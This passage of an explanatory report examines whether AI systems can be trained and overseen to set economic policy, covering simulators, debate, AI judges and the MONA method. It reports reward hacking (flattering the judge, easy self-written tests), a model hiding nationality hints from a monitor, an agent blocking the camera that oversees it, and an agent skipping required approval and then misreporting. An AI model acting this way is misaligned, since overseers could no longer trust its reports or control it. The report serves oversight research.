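where K is capital, L is labour and Z is productivity. The planner mostly chose lower income taxes, after which people worked 13.29% more hours. With 1 − α equal to two thirds, a common textbook value, the extra hours alone would raise output by about 8.7%. Nearly all of the gain therefore seems to depend on how people respond to lower taxes.

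The simulator predicts this response poorly for individual households, explaining only about 11% of the variation in how much people's hours changed in the 2020 to 2024 data. Its average response could be more accurate, since individual hours vary for many reasons. But if people increased their hours by only a third as much as the simulator predicts, the gain in output would be about 3%.

The equations also make it easy for extra work to raise output. Wages adjust until there is work for everyone who wants it, so people who offer more hours don't end up unemployed. In the version whose equations Mi, Ming and colleagues set out, public spending has no effect on productivity. A planner could cut taxes and school budgets without worse schooling lowering productivity in the simulation. The same omission made the tax holiday look attractive on the ministry's index.

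### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that policymakers cannot safely use past relationships between economic variables to predict the effects of a new policy, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

Suppose people spend 90% of a tax rebate that they expect to receive every year, but only 30% of one they expect to receive once. If p is the probability that people give to the rebate becoming permanent, the share they spend is

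b = 0.9p + 0.3(1 − p)

If past rebates rarely lasted, so that p was 0.1, people in the data would spend 36% of a rebate. A simulator fitted to those data would predict that a permanent rebate of $1,000 a year raises each person's spending by $360. The true figure would be $900 once people believed the rebate was permanent.

*Economic World Model* has this weakness because its households follow fixed rules learned from 2014 to 2018 data. When their incomes change, they respond as people did under the policies of those years. The AI Economist's agents maximise their own utility, so they learn new behaviour whenever taxes change. However, the researchers invented the utility function, and nobody knows how closely it matches what people want. A ministry may have to choose between agents that resemble people under existing policies and agents that adapt to new policies but have partly invented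 goals.

Language models might offer both, since their training data includes a great deal about how people respond to taxes. The simulated workers in Karten and colleagues' study did adapt to new rates, but the planner had to give them time. It reached 62% of the best possible welfare when it could change taxes every 8 steps, and 90% with 128 steps between changes. Real people may take years to retrain or move house, so a ministry that judged a policy by its first few months would face a similar problem.

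### Different outcomes from the same policy

Even if a simulator describes everyone's motives correctly, one policy can lead to any of several stable outcomes. For example, 100 firms might each be deciding whether to expand. Expanding costs a firm 10 but earns it an extra 0.2 for every other firm that expands, because the other firms' new workers become its customers. A firm that expands alone loses 10, but if all the others expand too, it gains 0.2 × 99 − 10 = 9.8. "Everyone expands" and "nobody expands" are therefore both *equilibria*, situations in which no firm can gain by changing its decision alone.

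Gasztowtt and colleagues include this in their definition of the planner's problem:

best policy = the φ that maximises E[u(φ, π)], with π drawn from 𝓔(φ)

Here φ is the policy, u is the planner's payoff, π is the behaviour of all the agents and 𝓔(φ) gives the probability of each equilibrium under that policy. In practice, the training method and the agents' starting behaviour determine which equilibrium a simulation reaches, but a real economy may reach a different one.

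Suppose a policy raises output by 5% in the good equilibrium and lowers it by 2% in the bad one. If 90% of simulations reach the good equilibrium, the expected gain is 4.3%. If the real chance of reaching it is only 20%, the policy lowers output by 0.6% on average. The ministry would need to see the full range of simulated outcomes as well as the average, and look for evidence about which equilibrium its own economy is in.

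A simulator can also mislead if it assumes that what is true of one firm is true of all. Suppose a firm has sales of 100 and pays wages of 60, for a profit of 40. If it alone cuts wages by 10%, its wage bill falls to 54 and its profit rises to 46. But if every firm does the same and workers spend all their wages, each firm's sales also fall by 6. Profits stay at 40 and the economy sells 6% less, though lower prices might soften the fall. A planner trained on the accounts of single firms would recommend the wage cut, while a good simulation of the whole economy would show the fall in sales. That is an advantage over the simulated offices and vending businesses that developers use to train and test agents, but it depends on modelling the links between wages, spending and prices correctly.

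### Testing a simulated policy in a real economy

The ministry could first test the simulator on past reforms. Its builders would leave out all data from after a reform, have it predict the reform's effect, and compare the prediction with the effect measured in a trial or natural experiment. This would test how well the simulator predicts the response to a policy change, which checking an ordinary forecast does not. A simulator that predicted the effects of twenty varied reforms better than economists' existing models would deserve some trust.

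The ministry could also run the planner's chosen policy in a simulator that the planner had never used. Disagreement between the simulators would be a useful warning, but agreement would not prove that the policy works, because economists often build the same assumptions into different models. Mi, Ming and colleagues compared their simulator with an established model of government borrowing that the economist Mark Gertler published in 1999. On a path where the government borrows heavily in the early years, output was 0.098% higher than on the reference path in their simulator, but 0.489% lower in Gertler's model. They point out that the comparison cannot show which model is right.

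The best evidence would come from a new randomised trial. The ministry could publish the simulator's predictions, then apply the simulator's policy in half of 400 districts and a policy designed by economists in the rest. Comparing the results would show whether the simulator had added anything to existing expertise. Such a trial could cover local subsidies or training schemes, but not interest rates or most national taxes. Confirming a national policy's effect would be much harder. A gain of 8.89% over eleven years is about 0.8 percentage points of growth a year. Even if countries adopted the policy at random, economists would need roughly 320 country-decades of data to detect that gain reliably.

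Neither Zheng and colleagues nor the builders of the later simulators report such a trial in a real economy. The closest they came was the game with paid players in 2020. Han, Li and colleagues (*From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies*, 2026) used language models to help find and classify 737 papers on simulated economies. They found almost no systems that researchers repeatedly corrected against new real-world data while the simulation ran. They did not check for one-off policy trials, so someone may have published one.

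## Can people and AI assistants judge a decision before its results are known?

Testing a simulated policy on a real economy takes years, so the ministry may prefer to have its economists score each proposal as soon as the system makes it. Their scores would be *process feedback*, which rewards steps or plans before their results are known, or regardless of those results. *Outcome feedback* rewards what happens after the system acts.

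Outcome feedback based on early growth would reward the tax holiday funded by school cuts, while an economist giving process feedback can mark the plan down on the first day because of the harm to schools. But process feedback also passes on economists' mistakes, such as a false belief about land taxes, which is why Silver and Sutton object to human prejudgement.

Process feedback works best when a judge can check each step separately, as a teacher does when marking a proof line by line. A ten-year economic plan may be hundreds of pages long, and no single economist knows enough about ports, schools and tax law to check all of it. Researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for methods that help people supervise work they could not evaluate on their own.

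### Iterated amplification

Christiano and colleagues proposed one such method in 2018. It starts with a person, H, and a system, X, that at first answers questions at random. Training then repeats four steps:

1. H takes a question, puts simpler sub-questions to copies of X, and combines their answers.
2. A second model, H′, learns to imitate how H chooses sub-questions and combines answers.
3. H′ and copies of X answer many more questions in the same way, without the person.
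4. X learns to give those answers directly, without the sub-questions.

In the first rounds, X's answers are useless, and H can answer only the easiest questions. X learns to copy H's answers to those. H can then use X's help to answer slightly harder questions, and X learns to copy those answers too.

One of the experiments used a fixed way of shuffling 64 items. X had to work out where an item ends up after many shuffles. If σ(x) is the new position of an item that starts at position x, then

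σ³²(x) = σ¹⁶(σ¹⁶(x))

H can therefore find the position after 32 shuffles by asking X two questions about 16 shuffles. Once X has learned to answer questions about 32 shuffles directly, H can use it for longer sequences.

Christiano and colleagues tried five puzzles of this sort, with a hand-written program in the role of H. X learned all five almost as fast as a system trained on the correct answers, though each question took about twice as much computation. The program supplied only 6,000 to 24,000 decompositions per puzzle, a number an expert could conceivably provide. Ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of labelled examples, which is too many for an expert to supply.

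The researchers conceded that these results do not show whether people can break down interesting real problems, or whether a model could learn the messy ways people would do it. They also expected realistic tasks to need far more examples. In the puzzles, every chain of sub-questions ended in simple ones, such as where an item goes after a single shuffle, and the training program always answered those correctly. A question about output in 2036, however, may break down into questions that nobody can answer yet.

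Christiano and colleagues argued that the method could still work on complex problems because organisations often achieve more than any of their members could alone. The division of labour does not have to be efficient, since X can learn from the answers of ten copies of itself even if they do only 10% better than one. This seems plausible for checking whether a budget conflicts with the law. But extra copies bring no new information about the world, so if H and X both believe that land taxes lower growth, a thousand copies of X will believe it too.

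### Dividing up a port reform

Christiano and colleagues gave the comparison of two transit system designs as their example of a real task for the method. They divided the question into usefulness, cost and risks, then divided these again, for instance into likely passenger numbers and the cost of comparable projects.

The ministry can do the same with one of its own questions. Its system proposes opening the country's main container port at night and replacing paper customs forms with electronic ones. Will output be higher in ten years as a result?

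| Sub-question | What could answer it | When |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the country's trade uses the port? | Customs records | Now |
| Does the law allow night shifts? | The labour code | Now |
| Has the proposal added up its costs correctly? | The proposal's own figures | Now |
| Did containers move faster at other ports after similar reforms? | Those ports' records | Now, though other changes may explain it |
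| Will they move faster here? | A trial at one terminal | Within a year |
| Will exporters build more factories? | Investment figures | After several years |
| Will a rival port cut its fees in response? | The rival's price list | After the reform, if at all |
| What would the same money have achieved elsewhere? | An estimate only | Never directly |

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on the lower rows. Goods worth 30% of the country's output pass through the port, and a trial finds that the reform saves 2% of their value. Let m be the amount by which tenth-year output rises for each unit of cost saved, once firms have responded. The same money, spent on roads, would have raised tenth-year output by 0.4%. The net gain, as a percentage of output, is

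gain = 0.30 × 2 × m − 0.4 = 0.6m − 0.4

If economists can say only that m lies between 0.5 and 2.5, the reform could do anything from lowering output by 0.1% to raising it by 1.1%. More accurate customs records would not narrow this range much.

Checking the simpler parts is still worthwhile. If the proposal had counted every container twice, it would have put the trade at 60% of output and the gain at between 0.2% and 2.6%. The ministry would have approved the reform without noticing that it might do harm. The ministry doesn't need to know m exactly, because good evidence that m is above two thirds would justify the reform. Ports that reformed earlier might provide that evidence, if economists could rule out other explanations for what happened there.

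### Assistants and opponents

Somebody still has to check the answers to the sub-questions, and Leike, Krueger and colleagues propose training assistants to help in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. In their method, *recursive reward modelling*, developers first train a system on a narrow task that people can judge without help. People then use that system as an assistant while they judge a more capable one, and their judgements train the more capable system's reward model. The more capable system can later assist with a still harder task. For example, assistants might help a person judge a fantasy novel written by an AI system by summarising the plot and checking the grammar, so that the person doesn't have to read every page.

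The method assumes that evaluating a result is easier than producing it. This is usually true of a cost estimate, which an assistant can compare with the prices of earlier projects. It is less true of a forecast, because its reader knows no more about the next ten years than its writer. Leike and colleagues list delayed effects among the reasons people need help with evaluation, but an assistant can only predict those effects.

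They also warn that people must divide up the evaluation without leaving anything out. If no assistant looks at schools, the system may cut school budgets to pay for the port. As one remedy, they suggest having another system criticise the list of things to check. They leave open whether small mistakes by one generation of assistants would lead to larger ones in the next.

In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a person or a weaker AI system decides which answer is right. The judge doesn't have to check everything, because each debater has a reason to point out the other's mistakes. If one system claims that trade worth 60% of output passes through the port, its opponent can show the judge that the claim is based on a table that counts containers twice.

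A dishonest debater may be able to win by making its argument too complicated to check. It could defend a port forecast with a model of 400 equations, so that its opponent suspects a mistake but cannot find it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) designed rules against this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One system, the prover, divides its claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. The prover then has to choose a probability to dispute and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If the prover has hidden a flaw so well that neither side can find it, the estimator can assign low probabilities, and the prover cannot reliably show that any is unreasonable.

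Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover while using a similar amount of computation. An honest prover can also win, but only with a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion does not change much when the probabilities of the smaller claims change slightly. (The version of July 2026 corrects an error in the main theorem, which came from an earlier definition of stability.)

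An argument that needs 20 independent claims to all be true is not stable. If each claim is 99% likely to be true, the conclusion is 82% likely (0.99²⁰). At 95% per claim, this falls to 36%. Forecasts of growth over ten years often rest on long chains of claims, so these rules would reject many of them, including some correct ones. The proof also relies on people judging the smallest claims correctly, which they can do for the number of containers in a table but not for a rival port's fees in 2033.

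### People as judges of debates

Experiments with human judges have given debate moderate support. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for five experiments about little-known developments in science and technology. Participants chose between two statements, read arguments written by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half started with a false general belief about the topic.

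Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate between two copies of the model. Among people who read arguments from a single adviser, who might be defending either statement, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance. Debate corrected some false beliefs, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

When Carro and colleagues combined the participants' answers into group votes and gave more weight to confident people, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy.

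Debaters can also win judges over with rhetoric. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, gave 369 people AI-written debates about detective stories, in which one side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used a style of argument that exploits a common bias in human judgement. On average this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was right. The researchers kept only manipulated debates that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so less carefully selected rhetoric might have a smaller effect, but training a system on judges' verdicts also selects for rhetoric that works on them.

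People can also trust an AI system too much. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), judges could see the answers of a system they knew was usually right, and the researchers found it difficult to give them useful help. The ministry's economists would be in a similar position after a few years of good proposals.

### AI systems as judges

A system in training may produce millions of answers, far more than people can read, so developers often use an AI judge, a model that scores another model's answers. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that on disputed claims about COVID-19, AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges.

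In Carro and colleagues' experiments, the effect of debate varied between AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this fall could be due to chance.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such mixed results. They tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual puzzles. The stronger model in each pair proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and the weaker model judged whether it was correct. Adding the critic raised a combined measure of the judge's accuracy by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no clear difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising correct answers and the judge checked its objections. In the two pairs without a gain, the critic was no better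 than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat objections without checking them.

Most of the gain came from judges who stopped accepting wrong answers. A single criticism was enough to produce the gain, and further rounds of argument added no measurable improvement. Elasky and colleagues also summarise a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues, who tested four kinds of oversight in games. All four succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger relative to its overseer.

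These experiments tested judges on finished arguments, but a system in training has many chances to learn what its judge rewards. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model to solve competition mathematics problems, with a weaker, fixed model as the judge. In one version the judge saw only the solution. In the other, the model being trained also played a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes it won, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

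| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| AI judge after a debate | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers. Its larger benefit came later in training, when having a critic kept the solver's accuracy near its peak. Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments that imitated the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. Stable accuracy matters because a developer who has no correct answers cannot tell when to stop training.

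But Kenton and colleagues had to limit the critic to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long texts. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will teach systems to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the debaters. They also say the benefit may not carry over to tasks without clear right answers, and the ministry's question is one of those.

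### Panels and rubrics

Using several judges barely reduced errors in *SLMJury* (2026), which combined five small models into every possible panel of three. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge, because the strongest judges mostly made the same mistakes.

The arithmetic of averages explains why. If each of n judges has an error with a variance of 1, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of c, the average of their scores has an error variance of

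c + (1 − c)/n

With c = 0.8, using three judges instead of one reduces the variance from 1 to 0.87, and using a hundred reduces it only to 0.80. The formula also applies to economists who learned from the same textbooks.

Discussion may not help a panel made up of copies of one AI model. When Carro and colleagues required three copies of a model to agree on an answer, judges in the minority changed their answers 54% of the time, compared with 5% for judges in the majority. When panels did not have to agree, minority judges switched to the majority's answer more often if they had been right than if they had been wrong, except on panels that mixed different models.

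Developers can also give their judges a *rubric*, a list of criteria with points for each. For the port, it might give 40 points for a correct cost estimate, 30 for evidence from comparable ports and 30 for a discussion of the risks. Judges who follow it will probably score plans more consistently, and the ministry can see why a plan scored badly. But Elasky and colleagues point out that experts are needed to write the rubric, in a process that was supposed to need fewer of them. A thorough plan could also earn all 100 points whether the reform would raise output by 1.1% or lower it by 0.1%, because the rubric measures how well the forecast is justified rather than how accurate it is.

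*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a method in which AI systems work together to reduce a disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can check. The method does not score plans. For the port, it might show the ministry that its advisers agree about the waiting times and disagree only about m. The economists would then know to study m, but they would still have to estimate it.

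### Approving one step at a time

Judges who score proposals separately can miss a scheme that spans several of them. For example, the system might recommend in its second year that the port publish estimates of its traffic instead of counts, then in its fifth year supply estimates that make its reforms look successful. Neither step would look alarming by itself. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this multi-step reward hacking and describes a training method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", that removes the incentive for it.

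Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the system to choose the action at time t that leads to the highest total of present and future rewards:

r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)

MONA trains each action only on

r(t) + A(t)

where A(t) is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The overseer has to give this approval without using the action's actual consequences. The system can still learn to make long-term plans, but only plans whose steps the overseer expects to be useful.

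The table applies both rules to three invented proposals. The example is simplified so that each action's later rewards do not depend on what the system does next.

| Proposal | Immediate reward | Later rewards | Approval | Total under ordinary training | Total under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the road to the port | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Replace traffic counts with estimates | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
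| Introduce a land tax | 0 | 2 | −0.3 | 2 | −0.3 |

Ordinary training favours the false statistics over the road repair, and MONA does not. But if the land tax would raise output and the overseers wrongly doubt it, MONA discourages the tax too. The tax and the false statistics earn identical later rewards, so only the overseers' opinion can distinguish them.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small experiments. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, and its reward depended partly on how many of those tests the program passed. With ordinary training it learned to write correct but very easy tests. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on the researchers' own tests. With MONA the measured reward was lower and the programs were better.

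The second experiment used invented loan applications. The model had to summarise an application without mentioning nationality, then decide on the loan from its summary. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary, and a monitoring model did not detect the hints. With MONA, the model did about as well as it could have done without using nationality.

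In the third, an agent on a grid earned a reward for pushing boxes into a hole, and a camera was supposed to end the game after one box. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then push both in, while an agent trained with MONA pushed in only one. Adding random errors to the overseer's approval made the agent less reliable. But even with large errors, the researchers could find a planning horizon, sometimes longer than MONA's single step, at which the agent did the task properly without blocking the camera.

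All three tasks were short, and the researchers designed them to tempt the system into cheating. The results therefore show that MONA can prevent cheating, but not how often cheating would occur in a real ministry.

How the overseer formed its approval mattered a great deal. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary. The hints about nationality came back, because summaries with hints led to better decisions and so earned more approval. The ministry should therefore not score the port reform by the growth that follows. It could still use the results of old reforms to improve its economists' judgement of new ones, as long as it did not revise the rewards for the old steps.

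Farquhar and colleagues say that a system trained with MONA will, almost by definition, earn less reward than one trained normally. Their example is the famous 37th move in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which expert players at first took for a mistake and an overseer would not have approved. MONA also does not prevent tricks that need only one step, such as a single misleading proposal that an economist likes. The researchers think that current systems probably do not need the method, and present it as preparation for much more capable ones.

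### How much foresight the judge needs

Under MONA, everything the system learns about the distant future comes from the overseer's approval. The quality of its plans therefore depends on how well approval predicts results. Write ρ for the correlation between the judge's scores and the plans' true effects on output. If both follow bell curves and the true effects have a standard deviation of 1% of output, the best-scoring of 1,000 plans has an average true effect of

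3.24 × ρ

per cent. A judge with perfect foresight finds a plan worth 3.2%, one with ρ = 0.5 finds a plan worth 1.6%, and one with ρ = 0.2 finds a plan worth only 0.6%. If ρ is zero, the ministry might as well choose at random, however carefully the judge has read the plans.

The port table suggests a limit on ρ. Divide each plan's effect into a part that judges can check now and a part that they have to forecast, and assume that the two are independent. Let q be the share of the variation between plans that comes from the checkable part. For a judge who gets that part exactly right, and whose forecasts of the rest have a correlation of f with the truth, the highest possible correlation is

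ρ = √(q + (1 − q) × f²)

If q is a quarter and the forecasts are worthless, ρ is 0.5 and further checking cannot raise it. If the forecasts reach a correlation of 0.3, ρ rises to about 0.56 and the chosen plan is worth 1.8% instead of 1.6%.

Amplification, assistants and debate mainly help judges with the part of a decision that can be checked. Carro, Liu, Kenton, Elasky and their colleagues all used questions that somebody already knew the answers to, and none asked judges to predict the effect of a policy. Debate might also improve forecasts, since an opponent can point to a country where a similar reform failed. But AI advisers would have to learn to foresee effects that economists cannot, and training them by rewarding accurate forecasts again requires knowing the results.

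The ministry can measure ρ for small decisions by asking its judges to score local projects before randomised trials and later comparing the scores with the results. By the same statistical standards as before, it would need roughly (2.8/ρ)² projects to show that the scores predict the results at all. That is about 30 projects if ρ is 0.5 and about 200 if ρ is 0.2, or more if the trials measure the effects imprecisely. Judges who do well on subsidies and training courses may still misjudge a change to the national tax system, for which no such test exists.

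### When the people affected disagree

People could agree on accurate predictions about the port and still want different decisions. Exporters would gain from the reform, residents would have lorries passing at night, and some customs clerks would lose their jobs. Christiano and colleagues noted that combining the answers to sub-questions takes value judgements, such as how much weight to give to distant harms. Leike and colleagues set aside the question of whose preferences a system should follow.

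A single score hides such disagreements. If exporters rate the reform 9 out of 10, residents 4 and clerks 2, the average is 5. A different reform that each group rates 5 would get the same reward, so training would not favour either one. Adding judges from each group makes the average more precise but still hides the disagreement. Voting raised accuracy in Carro and colleagues' experiment because each question had a right answer, but a vote on the port would mostly show which group was largest.

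Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, argue that a single score is suitable only when people can measure all the goals, compare them on one scale and legitimately trade one against another. When people disagree for good reasons, averaging their ratings loses information that the system needs. They propose that systems keep separate estimates for different goals and groups, treat some requirements as limits that no benefit can outweigh, and ask for instructions when goals conflict. Their paper is conceptual, and people would still have to choose the limits. For example, a parliament could decide that no clerk may lose a job at the port without an offer of retraining. The system would then have to look for the reform with the highest output among those that met this condition, and faster growth could not justify breaking it.

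## Does what is learned on data-rich tasks carry over to data-poor ones?

A developer can use simulations, early indicators or expert judges to train a system on the ministry's own goal. It can instead train the system only on other tasks, where results are quick and plentiful, and hope that what the system learns carries over to economic policy.

Ngo called this the *generalisation-based approach* in 2020, when he argued that a chief executive's job supplies too few examples for direct training. In the task-based approach, developers instead train a system on each job it will do. Ngo's main evidence that broad skills can carry over came from human history. People's brains evolved while their ancestors hunted, gathered food and dealt with small groups of neighbours, yet some people today can learn to run a central bank in a few years.

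For the approach to work, both the system's skill and its aim have to carry over. A system that can plan a software project must also be able to plan a tax reform, and if it tried to do what its users wanted during training, it must still try to do so when it works for a government ministry. The ministry would probably notice if the skill didn't carry over, because the system would write clumsy budgets. If only the aim failed to carry over, the system would write competent budgets that served some other purpose, which is a case of goal misgeneralisation.

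### Practising in imaginary companies

Much of the practice now takes place in reinforcement learning environments, programs in which a system can act, see what happens and earn a reward. In an Epoch AI newsletter, Barber and Denain describe these environments as central to how leading companies train their models. They cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had discussed spending over $1 billion on them within a year.

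Some of these environments imitate whole firms. Cirrus Sleep is a simulated pillow manufacturer, built by the technology company Turing, with accounts, performance reviews, workplace disputes and office gossip. The Atlantic described it in a December 2026 report, which the American radio station WOWO summarised. Companies hire former lawyers, bankers and consultants to recreate the work they used to do. One simulated case is a wrongful-death lawsuit against an assisted-living facility, with more than 100 invented documents. Plato, a San Francisco start-up, raised $16 million from investors in October to build simulated jobs (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*).

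An imaginary company is useful for training only if somebody or something can grade the work. Microsoft's ThinkingBox grades an agent by the records it leaves behind. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, used it to build 507 tasks at five invented firms: a shop, a hotel booking service, a car insurer, a bank and a consultancy. Each attempt has four steps:

1. ThinkingBox resets the firm's databases to a fixed starting state.
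2. A language model plays a customer or employee, who makes a request and gives further details only if the agent asks.
3. The agent consults the firm's policy, looks up records and changes them.
4. A program compares the final databases with the correct end state.

The reward comes at the end and is the product of all the checks:

V = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ

Each c is 1 if the check succeeds and 0 if it fails, so one wrong, missing or extra change reduces the reward to zero. The agent may take any route to the correct end state.

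In one example from *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026), a traveller with a $1,450 booking asks to move from a suite to a deluxe room. The firm's policy requires a manager's approval first. Qwen3.8-27B, an openly available model, made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts and told the traveller it was done. Microsoft's researchers then gave the model 50 steps of reinforcement learning on tasks outside the 507. Afterwards it left the booking alone in all 20 attempts, and the number of tasks it completed correctly all 20 times rose from 38 to 107.

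Li and colleagues report that training raised the model's success rate on single attempts from 51.7% to 60.8%, slightly above OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra (58.3%), and below Claude Opus 5 (66.5%). Practice on some office tasks can therefore improve performance on others. However, the skill only had to carry over to a similar setting, with the same kind of simulated office and the same kind of reward as in training.

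Success also varied widely between the five firms. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, succeeded in 68.6% of attempts at the shop but only 8.3% at the car insurer. The researchers also trained a smaller Qwen model, whose success rate rose from 19.9% to 41.9% at the shop but only from 1.2% to 2.4% at the bank.

A ministry gets only one attempt at a decade, so it also needs the model to be reliable. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of attempts on average, but its success rate varied widely between tasks. It succeeded 20 times in a row on 47.5% of them and averaged only about 36% on the rest. With a 66.5% chance on every attempt at every task, it would almost never have succeeded 20 times in a row (0.665²⁰ is about 0.03%). The ministry cannot tell from the overall average whether a budget would be one of the tasks the model does reliably.

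Li and colleagues excluded tasks with several defensible outcomes because their program needed a single correct end state. Most of a finance ministry's work would be excluded for the same reason. In 477 of the 507 tasks, the checks also don't cover what the agent tells the customer. An agent that updated the booking correctly and then lied about it would earn the full reward, so training on these tasks could teach an agent to keep records correctly without teaching it to be honest about them.

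### How long a task can be

A hotel booking takes minutes, while the ministry's goal takes ten years. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how success changes with the length of a task. It estimates how long skilled people need for each task, most of them in software, and records how often a model succeeds. It then fits a curve of the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, and b sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's *50% time horizon*, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

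| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The horizon grew at least 270-fold in three years. The first three figures come from METR's table of January 2026, and a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The correction hardly affects the trend, but METR is running out of tasks long enough to measure the horizon, and it considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the collection has only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Estimates are often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, and fitting other reasonable curves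 would lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35%.

Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for a national budget. With b = 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of 4 hours. But METR (2026) explained that the 80% figure is not a separate measurement, because the fitted curve has only two adjustable numbers. Improvement on very hard tasks can therefore flatten the curve and lower the model's 80% horizon.

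One person working full-time for the ministry's decade puts in about 20,000 hours. That is 1,250 times 16 hours, or a little over ten doublings. If the trend continued that far, these doublings would take two and a half years at the rate in METR's January table (one every 89 days since 2024), or about three and a half years at the rate Anthropic reported in June 2026 (one every four months).

Even if the trend continued, this calculation would not show whether a model can foresee slow effects. METR's horizon measures how long a person would have to work on a task, not how long anyone has to wait for the result. A developer can test a program within minutes of finishing it, even if writing it took 16 hours, but an economist might draft a tax reform in two weeks and wait ten years to learn what it did. A long horizon does show that a model can stay focused on a goal throughout a long task,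 which the ministry needs.

Software shows how far models' skill can extend when checking is quick. In MirrorCode, a test described in the newsletter Import AI (2026), models rebuild large existing programs. At least one run was perfect for 17 of 25 programs, and the best run scored over 99% for four more. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both rebuilt, in several programming languages, a 16,000-line program for handling evolutionary trees, at a cost of $100 to $400. Testers can check a rebuilt program against the original, but the ministry has no such reference for judging how its decade went.

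*Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Myers, Ji and Eysenbach, 2025) offers some theory about when skill at short tasks should extend to long ones. It studies systems that train on nearby goals and then have to reach distant ones. It connects success with a kind of invariance, in which a system takes the same next step whether its goal is the distant place or a waypoint on the route there. For example, a driver going from Paris to Rome through Lyon takes the same first turns as a driver going only to Lyon. A system that behaves this way and can reach any nearby goal can reach a distant one through a series of waypoints.

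Nobody knows the waypoints to the ministry's goal. More investment in the second year often leads to more output in the tenth, but as the one-year subsidy for machines showed, investment can rise without bringing the economy closer to that goal.

### From 100 days to 10,000

Ngo discussed the transfer of aims with Paul Christiano, who led the 2018 paper on amplification, in online comments in 2021. They asked whether a system trained on tasks of up to 100 days would behave sensibly over 10,000 days, or about 27 years. The discussion was part of a wider argument about whether AI could gradually take control of the future away from people.

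Christiano thought such a system might well learn to plan over the longer period. For instance, a model could learn to predict its own judgement a minute later and build long predictions out of many short ones, as in temporal difference learning. He worried about what the longer plans would aim for. A system that has learned over 100 days to raise *reported* satisfaction might still try to raise it over 10,000 days, with far more opportunity to influence the reports. He called it "completely unclear" that generalising to longer horizons implies generalising "from the measurable to the unmeasurable".

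Ngo replied that a longer task is usually a different task. Increasing someone's knowledge over ten minutes means telling them things, but over a year it might mean doing original research. An aim as specific as reducing reported crime would therefore have too few similar examples in training to carry over to a project lasting years. An aim of following instructions would have many more, because developers can provide instructions of every kind, in simulations and in text. Ngo saw no reason for a system with that aim to prefer goals that are easy to measure, so if the ministry asked it for prosperity, it would try to produce prosperity.

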